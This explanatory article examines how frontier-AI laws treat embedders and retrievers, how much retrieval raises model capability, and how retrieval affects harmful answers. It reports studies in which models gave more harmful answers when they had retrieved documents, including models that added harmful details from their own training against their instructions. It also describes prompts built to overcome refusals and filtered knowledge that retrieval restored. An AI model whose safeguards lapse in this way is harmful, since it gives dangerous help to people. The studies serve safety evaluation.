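SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack.

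The phrase "generality of output" is the main obstacle to covering an embedder under California's law. The more natural reading is that the model itself must produce varied content. That would exclude embedders, and probably rerankers too, although California has not written an explicit generation test like the Commission's. Gemini Embedding 2, for example, produces a list of numbers whatever the input. Those numbers can serve many purposes, from search to sorting customer complaints, but the law separately requires a model to be adaptable to many tasks, so "generality of output" would add little if it also meant a range of uses.

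California counts the computation spent on a parent model. The total includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If Google used more than 10^26 operations to train the version of Gemini behind its embedder, the embedder would start out above the threshold. Most embedders have much smaller parents. The total for Qwen3-Embedding-8B is less than a fiftieth of the threshold, and a parent trained on 36 trillion tokens would need about 460 billion parameters to cross it.

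Counsel Stack's text defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 line. An outside company that used a tiny fraction of that to convert someone else's frontier model would probably not qualify, even if the finished embedder counted as a frontier model. SB 53 also has a separate category for frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

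California leaves much of the testing to the companies. Their frontier AI frameworks must document how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the law's definition of a framework doesn't specify which tools testers should attach to a model. The legislature also found that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). That finding concerns foundation models, so it applies more to smaller generative models than to search components.

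### New York and Congress

New York passed a frontier law, the RAISE Act, in 2025 and then amended it to follow SB 53 closely, so an embedder's position there is probably much the same as in California. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal law that would build on SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 and override state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, objected that the proposal relies on measurements that don't yet exist. It pointed out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate even biological and chemical capability. Without one, nobody can say which retriever or corpus a legally required test should include.

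The bill in Congress closest to these state laws is the FRONTIER Act. Its sponsors drew it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, and it would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and counts compute from both the original training run and any substantial modification a developer makes to an earlier foundation model. If a developer turned its frontier model into an embedder, the frontier model's training compute would therefore count toward the embedder's total, provided the embedder still counted as a foundation model.

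The bill's definition of catastrophic risk may matter more for retrieval. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this is a risk that a frontier model materially contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A model could do so by, for example, giving someone assistance "not otherwise publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon. SB 53 similarly excludes information that people can find publicly elsewhere.

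These provisions make it hard to count a retriever that searches the open web, because every document it returns is already public, however hard it was to find. They could still apply to a retriever that searches a private corpus. A generator might also combine public documents into advice that none of them contains. The public availability of the sources would then not be decisive, but the generator's contribution would matter more under the law than the retriever's.

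The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it went to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and members would have to reintroduce any bill that hadn't passed by then.

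### The 2023 order and biological data

An earlier US rule could cover a model that generates nothing. In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the government on "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the order's two complementary definitions of this term. One described models by their size, breadth and dangerous abilities. The other, a temporary technical rule, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, with more than 10^23.

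The order's computing threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than its general one, and it depended on a model's training data instead of its output. A protein language model that only scored sequences could cross it as easily as one that designed new ones. A text embedder could not, even if its users searched only biology papers, because it had learned mainly from ordinary text. The order could therefore include non-generative models in biology without covering every search engine, but it still relied on computation, which is a crude measure of danger.

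President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act sets a separate threshold for biological models in its definition of a frontier model, so a specialised protein model would count as one only if it exceeded the general 10^26 threshold and also qualified as a foundation model.

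## How much does a better retriever add to what a model can do?

Researchers measure how much a retriever adds by substituting it for another, keeping everything else the same, and recording the change in success rate. That change depends on the retriever being replaced, the generator and the corpus. The clearest measurements come from harmless tasks, such as hard trivia and science exams.

### Two retrievers and two generators

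BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find on the web. When a model searches the live web, testers can't tell how much of its score comes from the search engine. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) therefore replaces the live web with a fixed corpus. OpenAI's o3 model searched for web pages that supported each answer, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. The benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, including many that look relevant but don't help. Each search returns five documents, and the model sees roughly the first page of each.

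The researchers ran a range of generators on this corpus, once with BM25 keyword search and once with the embedder Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Two of the generators were OpenAI's GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, a much weaker open model:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Keyword search | Embedding search | Gain from the embedder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 6.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 14.2 points |
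| Gain from the stronger generator | 52.4 points | 59.8 points | |

If the contributions simply added up, GPT-5 with the embedder would score 3.5 + 6.9 + 52.4 = 62.8%. It scored about 7 points more. Statisticians call this difference an interaction:

interaction = (70.1 − 55.9) − (10.4 − 3.5) ≈ 7 points

The weakest and strongest combinations of retriever and generator are 66.6 points apart. The embedder accounts for 6.9 points of that gap if the testers change the retriever first and 14.2 points if they change the generator first.

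Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from the embedder than the stronger GPT-5 did, rising 22.4 points, from 14.3% to 36.8%. The number of searches each model ran may explain why the gains differed. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average, even though its instructions told it to use the tool, so it rarely saw the better results. GPT-5 searched more than twenty times and could make up for poor results by trying new queries. Sonnet 4 searched nine or ten times, enough to use a good retriever but perhaps not enough to overcome a bad one. Gemini 2.5 Pro fits this explanation less well, since it searched six or seven times and gained only 9.6 points.

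Which model gains more from the embedder also depends on whether the gain is measured relatively or in percentage points. The embedder tripled Qwen3-32B's success rate and raised GPT-5's by only a quarter, but GPT-5 gained twice as many percentage points. If a developer set a threshold at 60% on this test, the embedder alone would move GPT-5 above it, while Qwen3-32B would stay far below.

The GPT-5 figures have held up. The conference version, *BrowseComp-Plus* (2026), repeats them. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) regraded the same answers with a different model and got 58.3% and 73.0%, a gain of 14.7 points.

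### Bigger corpora

A retriever can only find what is in its corpus, so researchers have also tried making the corpus larger. RETRO, an early system, had a collection of 1.75 trillion tokens, but its developers used the full collection only to test how well the model predicted text. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) was the first study of how a corpus of that size affects performance on practical tasks such as answering questions. The collection was awkward to use because fast searches needed more than 12 terabytes of memory.

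Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, made a smaller corpus called CompactDS. It holds 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics sites and forums, and one large server can search it in under a second. The researchers removed passages that closely matched the test questions. They then gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B some retrieved passages before each question on five exam-style benchmarks. Its average score rose in steps:

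| Setup | Average score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.3% |
| Three passages, chosen by a small embedder | 52.2% |
| Ten passages, chosen by the same embedder | 53.8% |
| Ten passages, with a larger embedder re-scoring the candidates | 55.1% |

Most of the improvement came from having retrieval at all. The larger embedder added 1.3 points, or 1.9 points when the model received only three passages.

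A stronger generator, Llama 3.3 70B, gained a third as much here as the smaller model, rising from 68.8% to 71.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its scores fell in physics, biology and chemistry, with chemistry dropping from 50.8% to 45.4%. A large model has probably learned much of what these exams test, so a retrieved passage may add nothing new or distract it. The answers in BrowseComp-Plus are much more obscure, so even a strong model usually has to look them up.

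Lyu and colleagues also compared CompactDS with Google Search, a useful comparison because baselines for measuring uplift usually include search engines. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 51.3% with Google, nearly four points less than with CompactDS. Part of this gap may exist because the researchers used a stricter filter to remove leaked test questions from Google's results. QwQ 32B, a stronger reasoning model, scored 63.1% on the hardest GPQA questions with either source, up from 58.1% without retrieval. CompactDS would therefore have added nothing to that model's score on these questions over a baseline that included Google.

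Adding documents can also make the right ones harder to find. Chen and colleagues added millions of educational web pages to their corpus, making it almost a hundred times larger. Qwen3-32B's score with the embedder fell from 10.4% to 7.1%, while its score with keyword search (BM25) rose from 3.5% to 5.4%. The embedder's lead over keyword search shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Chen and colleagues think BM25 improved because a larger collection gives it a better estimate of which words are rare.

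Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, increased the size of a corpus in 28 steps. They used the documents of a fictional company and asked the same 500 questions each time. The relevant documents were always present, along with some deliberately misleading ones, and only the amount of other material grew. All three main methods got worse:

| Method | Score with 1,144 documents | Score with 511,959 documents |
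|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 74.7 | 50.5 |
| Embedding search | 58.1 | 29.9 |
| Agent that browses the files | 77.4 | 30.7 |

The poor result for embedding search is weak evidence about the best embedders, because Wang and colleagues used one with only 0.6 billion parameters. In BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B scored 4.1% with the same embedder and 10.4% with the 8-billion-parameter version.

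Even half a million documents is small next to the web. *CORE* (2026) uses a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million documents from a collection compiled independently of the questions. Tests like this should give a better idea of what a retriever adds in ordinary use.

### Retrieval as extra training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may be worth more than ten on another, which makes it hard to compare tools. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose developers train a model with an amount of computation C and then give it a search tool, which raises its score. Let C′ be the computation they would have needed to reach the higher score without the tool. Then

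compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the tool helps as much, on that test, as five times the training compute.

Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from retrieval using published results from RETRO, which looks up similar passages while it predicts the next word. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, a model with 172 million parameters and retrieval did better than a 7.5-billion-parameter model without it. All the models had trained on the same amount of text, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and retrieval was equivalent to multiplying that compute by at least 7.5 billion / 172 million ≈ 43. On general web text, the equivalent multiples were 8 and 17 for models of two different sizes. On two other data sets, retrieval made almost no difference. Adding retrieval to an existing model took less than 3.3% of the original training compute.

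The figure of 43 calls for caution because it concerns small models and next-word prediction, and Davidson and colleagues took it from other people's experiments instead of running their own. They also warn that a gain can be high because extra training compute does little for a particular test, which makes even a modest tool look impressive. Developers may also choose benchmarks that make their tools look better.

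The CompactDS results allow a rough estimate for newer models. Llama 3.3 70B has 8.75 times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and scored 20.5 points higher without retrieval. Retrieval gave the smaller model 6.8 points. If both models trained on about the same amount of text, and scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, then

compute-equivalent gain ≈ 8.75^(6.8 / 20.5) ≈ 2

The same calculation gives about 5 for MMLU-Pro, a broad and difficult exam, and only 1.2 for the physics questions in GPQA. These estimates are probably a little low, because the larger Llama is also newer and may have had better training.

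A gain of 2 is small beside 43, but it could still matter near a legal threshold. On those exams, a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations would perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10^25. The EU would count only the lower figure, which is below its threshold for systemic risk. Davidson and colleagues conclude that rules based on large training runs will miss such improvements. They advise developers to test for dangerous capabilities with the best tools available, and to leave a safety margin for tools that don't exist yet.

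### When plain search does as well

GPT-5's 14-point gain from the embedder depends partly on how good the keyword search it was compared with was. Hsu and colleagues adjusted BM25 to suit long documents and had it rank up to 1,000 results per query instead of five. They also gave the model separate tools for paging through the results and reading whole documents. GPT-5 then answered 74.6% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions with keyword search, slightly more than the 73.0% it got with the embedder in the original setup. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

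The reading tools changed along with the retriever, so the comparison doesn't isolate the retriever's effect. An embedder might have gained just as much from the new tools, but the main comparison doesn't include one that uses them. The result still suggests that much of the embedder's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a poorly configured alternative.

A good generator also improves keyword search by writing better queries. When Chen and colleagues entered each full question into BM25, its top 1,000 results contained 13.7% of the supporting documents, compared with 76.7% for the embedder. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the tuned BM25, the combined results of its searches contained 90.5% of them. The tuning explains some of that increase, but GPT-5 could also break a question into parts, guess names and try again.

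The benefit of a better retriever also depends on the documents and queries. *SAGE* (2026) found that keyword search (BM25) beat embedders built from language models. Its documents were about twice as long as those in BrowseComp-Plus, where the answer often appears near the beginning of the document. That position favours an embedder that reads only the first few thousand tokens, as the one in BrowseComp-Plus did. The agents in *SAGE* also tended to write short keyword queries instead of full sentences, which suits BM25.

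Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when it searched files with command-line tools than when it used an embedder, mostly because it made better use of the documents it found. It searched inside them for exact phrases and followed up on new names. For 142 of the 176 questions it got right with the command line but wrong with the embedder, the embedder had found at least one document containing the answer. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 nano, showed the same pattern on 100 questions. It found half as many of the answer documents with file search as with the embedder, but its accuracy was 73% with file search and 45% with the embedder.

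This advantage depends on a small corpus. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of documents to 200,000, the Claude agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was down to 37.5%, and the agent was making more than three times as many tool calls per question. The file-browsing agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment also did well at first and then fell behind. On the full corpus, it used up its allowance of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions. An agent can search a modest collection by reading through it, but in a very large one it needs a tool such as BM25 or an embedder to rank the documents first.

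Keyword search often won in the chat-history tests by Sen and colleagues, but these results are weaker evidence that agents can do without embedders. The test questions often depend on exact dates, numbers and phrases, and Sen and colleagues say that embeddings may do better where texts paraphrase the same idea. Their own agent software also gives the model 15 embedding results before it starts searching, so its keyword-only runs may have had help from an embedder. Scores also varied enough between experiments that a difference of a few points between retrievers means little. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code with keyword search, scored 76.7% in one experiment and 94.0% in another under what appear to be the same conditions.

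### Where the bottleneck lies

To find the limit of what retrieval can add, Chen and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 the right documents. It then answered 93.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, compared with 35.4% with the embedder and 14.6% with keyword search. Qwen3-32B went from 10.4% with the embedder to 83.3% with the right documents. Most of the benchmark's difficulty therefore lies in finding the documents, and even a fairly weak generator can usually answer once it has them.

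Finding documents that contain the answer also depends partly on the generator. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of these, some agents found a document containing the answer and others didn't. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the rest 2.2%. Success at finding these documents also accounted for more than half of the stronger agents' lead over the weakest. Strong models do well on such tests partly because they search well, so a simple division of credit between the model and the search tool will be misleading.

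Search can also succeed while the generator fails. In Hsu and colleagues' setup, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 used the same keyword search, which returned about 95% of the documents containing the answers. Haiku answered 54.8% of the questions and GPT-5.5 answered 83.1%. A retriever that found more of these documents could hardly have helped Haiku, but one that ranked them higher might have, because Haiku looked at excerpts from only 60% of them.

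Better embedders still help many agents. *ITER* (2026) trained a small embedder on records of an agent's searches and tested it with six agents of 4 to 120 billion parameters, changing only the retriever. On BrowseComp-Plus, the embedder improved accuracy by an average of 15.4% relative to a rival retriever, and it did better than the rival with every agent.

The retriever is most likely to be the bottleneck when the generator can't answer unaided, the useful documents don't contain the obvious search terms, and the collection is too large for an agent to explore by itself. It is easier to replace when the documents contain distinctive words, or when a capable agent can search many times and read far down the results. Removing the embedder from a strong agent may therefore lower its score only slightly, even though the same embedder more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4's score.

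## Does retrieval make harmful answers easier to get?

A better retriever often helps a model answer hard but harmless questions. But developers train generators to refuse harmful requests, so retrieval can lead to more harmful answers either by supplying knowledge the generator lacks or by making it less likely to refuse. Capability thresholds concern the supplied knowledge, while companies assess weakened refusals separately, as a problem with safeguards. Most experiments count harmful answers without separating these effects, so a large increase doesn't necessarily mean that retrieval has brought a model closer to a threshold.

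### Finding harmful passages

An embedder can't refuse a harmful request. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) measured how often retrievers find the passages a malicious user would want. They had a language model with weak safety training answer 520 harmful requests from a standard collection. They split the answers into 1,796 passages, mixed these into the text of English Wikipedia, and tested six retrievers that use embeddings. For comparison, they tested the retrievers on harmless questions that Wikipedia can answer, including a set called Natural Questions.

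| Retriever | Harmful requests: right passage first | Harmful requests: right passage in top five | Natural Questions: right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 34.4% | 44.5% |
| Contriever | 50.2% | 71.9% | 40.6% |
| Promptriever | 49.2% | 78.1% | 50.2% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.7% | 78.5% | 62.7% |
| NV-Embed | 59.0% | 78.5% | 59.6% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4% | 81.9% | 50.9% |

DPR and Contriever are older embedders, and the other four are built from large language models. All four newer models scored higher than both older ones on harmless questions and more often ranked the right harmful passage in the top five. So improving an embedder for ordinary search probably also makes it better at finding harmful text. But the relationship is loose. BGE-en-icl was the best on harmless questions and only third at ranking the right harmful passage first. Across the six retrievers, the correlation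 between the first and last columns is only about 0.5.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built from language models trained to refuse harmful requests, but this training made no visible difference. The two embedders ranked the right harmful passage first for 55.3% of requests on average, compared with 55.9% for NV-Embed and BGE-en-icl. Refusal training affects what a model writes, and embedders don't generate text. A company that turns a well-protected chatbot into an embedder therefore can't assume that the embedder will keep the chatbot's protections.

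The percentages are probably a poor guide to how well retrievers search real documents. The harmful passages were step-by-step instructions in the style of a chatbot, which stand out in an encyclopaedia. Five of the six retrievers ranked a harmful passage first for more than 90% of requests, though not always the right one. BehnamGhader and colleagues warn that retrievers may also favour machine-written text. Their main results don't include keyword search, so we can't tell from them how much embedders improve on older methods. Only 32 of the requests concerned chemical or biological weapons or drugs, and five of the six retrievers did worse on these than on the full set. A small language model wrote all the "right" passages, so some of them may not have worked as instructions.

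### Knowledge and willingness

For a generator that reads retrieved passages, a simple formula separates the two effects:

P(harmful answer) = P(model tries to answer) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

Suppose a model tries to answer 10% of harmful questions and gets 30% of those right, so it gives a correct harmful answer 3% of the time. With retrieval, it tries 20% of the time and gets 60% of those right, which raises the figure to 12%. Correct harmful answers have quadrupled, but the model's ability has only doubled, and the other factor of two comes from weaker refusals.

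Capability tests are meant to measure ability alone. Testers who use a version of the model that rarely refuses, as OpenAI does, would see the rise from 30% to 60% but miss the change in refusals. That is appropriate for deciding whether the model has reached a threshold. But once it has, the company has to show that its safeguards work, and a model that refuses harmful requests without retrieved documents may answer them when it has the documents.

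BehnamGhader and colleagues also gave retrieved passages to generators. With ten passages retrieved by NV-Embed, Meta's Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 67% of the requests. But their prompt also pressed the model to answer, in a deliberate attempt to overcome refusals, so this figure doesn't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of the prompt.

### When the documents contain the answer

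A poor retriever may never find the dangerous document, so a test that relies on one may not show how the generator would respond to it. To avoid this problem, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 987 harmful questions that Wikipedia articles can answer, and tested five open models on a balanced selection of 346. They asked each model every question four times: without documents, with a set that included the answer, with related documents that didn't contain it, and with random harmless ones. The table gives the share of correct answers.

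| Model | No documents | Answer present | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Every model did far better when the documents included the answer. Related documents without the answer barely helped, and in three cases the model did worse than with no documents. Most of the benefit therefore came from the specific information in the documents rather than from extra text on the topic.

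The improvement seems to come from the supplied knowledge, but some of it could come from weaker refusals. The table can't separate the two, because a model that knows the answer and refuses to give it gets the same score as a model that doesn't know. The models clearly differed in their willingness to answer harmful questions. With the answer present, Phi-4 got 91.9% of a separate set of harmless questions right but only 41.0% of the harmful ones, which suggests it was still refusing many of them. Ministral was less accurate than Phi-4 on the harmless questions but more than twice as accurate on the harmful ones.

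Indira Saravanan and Fraser also sorted refusals by the reason the model gave. With random documents, the model attributed more of its refusals to missing information, and it gave fewer correct answers. They argue that these refusals shouldn't count as safety. A model that declines only because its documents are irrelevant may well answer once a better retriever finds the right page. A company that tests its chatbot with a weak retriever could therefore overestimate its safeguards as well as underestimate its capability.

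The benchmark provides almost no evidence about biological weapons. Only 8 of the 987 questions, and 5 of the 346 that the researchers used, are on the topic, so one changed answer would move a model's score on it by 20 percentage points. Explosives account for 304 of the 987. The numbers are uneven because Wikipedia contains much more usable information on some dangers than others. Every answer is also in Wikipedia, so a correct answer isn't evidence of uplift over baselines that include search engines.

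### Adding back what a developer removed

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep a model ignorant of dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications, by removing it from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and others on filtered versions. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They never trained the models to behave like chatbots, so refusals don't complicate the results.

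The filtering worked when the models answered only from what they had learned in training. On the harder form of a standard test of knowledge related to biological threats, the filtered models scored close to chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filters had removed restored little of the missing knowledge.

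O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. When given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. A passage of a few hundred words could therefore supply information that the developers had filtered out.

The test was easy because O'Brien and colleagues asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially with the abstract. A model mostly had to read and copy. It didn't have to combine several papers or work out why an experiment had failed, tasks that are closer to the kinds of help that thresholds describe. The result is still the clearest evidence that a corpus can supply knowledge that a generator lacks. A developer who filters the training data and then tests the model without search may therefore place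 it below a threshold that it would reach with search.

Some safeguards can also limit a model's use of knowledge supplied to it. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics. Models trained this way did poorly on the biology questions even when the abstract contained the answer. But none of the defences withstood further training combined with retrieval. A company that keeps its model's weights private could even benefit from being able to add knowledge back, since it could reserve a sensitive corpus for trusted users.

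O'Brien and colleagues caution that someone who can connect a model to a search tool that finds dangerous information can probably use the tool without the model, so the model would add little uplift. This objection is strong for their own test, where a non-expert needs only the abstract. It is weaker when the useful information is spread across many technical papers that a novice would struggle to find or understand. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, so a model can clearly add something to search.

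### When the documents are harmless

Retrieval can also lead to harmful answers even when the documents contain nothing dangerous. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models. Each model answered with and without five Wikipedia paragraphs found by keyword search. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether the answers were safe. Eight models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama 3 8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

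An and colleagues then checked the paragraphs and found that all five paragraphs were safe for 94.7% of the questions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from five of the models.

| Model | No documents | All documents safe | At least one document unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
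| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Unsafe documents were much more dangerous individually, but they were rare. The figure for Llama 3 8B breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

More than four-fifths of its unsafe answers therefore came with safe documents, so removing every unsafe document would not have prevented most of them.

An and colleagues read some of these answers and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model used innocent information for a harmful purpose. At other times it added harmful details from its own training, even though its instructions were to use only the documents. In those cases, retrieval made the model more likely to share knowledge it already had, but not more capable. The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't prepare models for summarising sources, so a model given relevant documents treats the request as an ordinary summary.

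A weak generator, like a weak retriever, can make a system look safe. Gemma 7B seems to be an exception only because it was bad at using documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it got 42.5% right and refused 22.2%, while most of the other models got around 65% or more right and rarely refused.

Two features of the study limit what the exact shares can show. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, so they probably classed some unsafe documents as safe. Their 16 categories of harm also include political campaigning and unlicensed legal advice, which have little to do with mass-casualty weapons.

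Later work suggests that the effect varies greatly between models. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, when given related documents that did not contain the answer. The rate rose slightly for Phi-4, and only Qwen showed a clear increase.

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested eight open models that fetched a web page before answering a harmful request. They collected 1,405 real pages for 320 requests and sorted them by whether each page opposed or supported the harmful act. A judge scored each answer from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance.

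| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| A page on an unrelated topic | 1.72 |
| A relevant page that opposed the act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page that directly helped with it | 2.91 |

Pages that warned against the act still raised the average by 0.45 points, about two-fifths of the increase from pages that helped with it. Unrelated pages had no such effect. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the warning pages, so the models must have supplied them. The warning and helpful pages differed in length and source, which may explain part of the gap between their averages of 2.25 and 2.91.

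Qwen models account for much of this result. Warning pages raised the average score of the four Qwen models by about 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Gemma 3 12B's score fell slightly. This fits RAG-Safety-Bench, where the same Gemma model was largely unaffected and the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the outlier. Whether added documents weaken refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers trained the generator.

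The effect also doesn't seem to require a very good retriever. An and colleagues used ordinary keyword search. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that five models refused less often when given access to Wikipedia or the web. GPT-4o-mini, for example, refused 75% of one set of harmful requests without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 63% with the web, depending on the agent software. The margins of error were eight to ten points. Making the search more accurate had little further effect on safety.

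Retrieved documents weaken a generator's refusals as long as they are on the right topic, and even basic search can usually find such documents. Supplying knowledge the generator lacks can require finding a particular document that contains the answer. Replacing keyword search with a strong embedder should therefore matter more for the generator's capability than for its refusals.

### Agents that decide when to search

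In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the documents or ran one search per question. Agents write their own queries and decide whether to search, which gives them more chances to refuse, but also to make mistakes. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents gave harmful answers up to twice as often as the same language models without search. After further training that rewarded only correct answers, the rate was up to three times that of the original models. Harmful answers were more common when the agent chose to search, and more common still when its queries were unsafe.

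Zhan and colleagues then trained agents with rewards for safe answers and safe queries as well as correct answers. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut harmful answers by more than 90%, while accuracy on harmless questions stayed close to that of the agent rewarded only for correctness. Developers can therefore restore many of the lost refusals without giving up search. The researchers trained only two models, both from the Qwen family that reacted so strongly to warning pages, so the problem and the improvement may be larger or smaller in other models.

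An agent can also refuse before it has seen any documents. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave models a web address along with a harmful request and recorded whether they fetched the page. The three closed models in the study, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% when asked only to summarise the same page. They were evidently reacting to the request, but not reliably enough to keep dangerous pages out of their context.

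Counting harmful searches can be a poor way to judge how often a model gives harmful answers. Among seven open models, an average of 74.5% of the answers given after fetching a page were harmful. But Mistral 7B fetched a page for only 7.8% of harmful requests and still gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly from its own knowledge. A company that counted only harmful searches would have judged it the safest of the seven, although it was one of the worst. Blocking its access to search would have prevented few of its harmful answers.

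### From small models to frontier systems

Most of the generators in these studies have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Results from the few larger commercial models suggest that retrieval weakens refusal less in well-protected systems, though it still has some effect. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, warning pages raised the harmfulness scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points on the five-point scale. They raised the scores of two Gemini Flash models by 0.39 and 0.61, close to the effect on the open models. An and colleagues similarly found that retrieval clearly affected GPT-4o but hardly affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3 70B did only slightly better with documents than Llama 3 8B.

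All these commercial models are at least a year old, and newer ones may have had safety training that includes search. Companies also put filters around their chatbots to catch dangerous requests and answers, and these experiments mostly left the filters out, so the measured rates are poor estimates of what a user would get from a current frontier product. They are more relevant to open-weight models that people run without filters. But a determined user can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, and retrieval then matters only for the knowledge it supplies.

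The evidence on supplied knowledge should carry over better, because every strong generator can read a document and use what it contains. There is also some direct evidence from stronger models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing substantially improves results on OpenAI's biological risk evaluations. How much retrieval adds will depend on what the model has already learned. A frontier model has probably learned most of what Wikipedia contains, so the large gains in RAG-Safety-Bench may shrink, just as Llama 3.3 70B gained less from retrieval on science exams than a smaller Llama model did. Obscure or unpublished documents could still add a great deal, but none of these experiments used a private collection of specialist reports.

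AI companies are in the best position to fill these gaps. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because asking them the benchmark's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, and they encourage researchers with internal access to run it. A company could also test its released model and a version that rarely refuses, each with and without retrieval. Any gain from retrieval in the version that rarely refuses would measure the knowledge that the documents supply. If the released model refused less often with documents, the company would know that its safeguards needed improvement.

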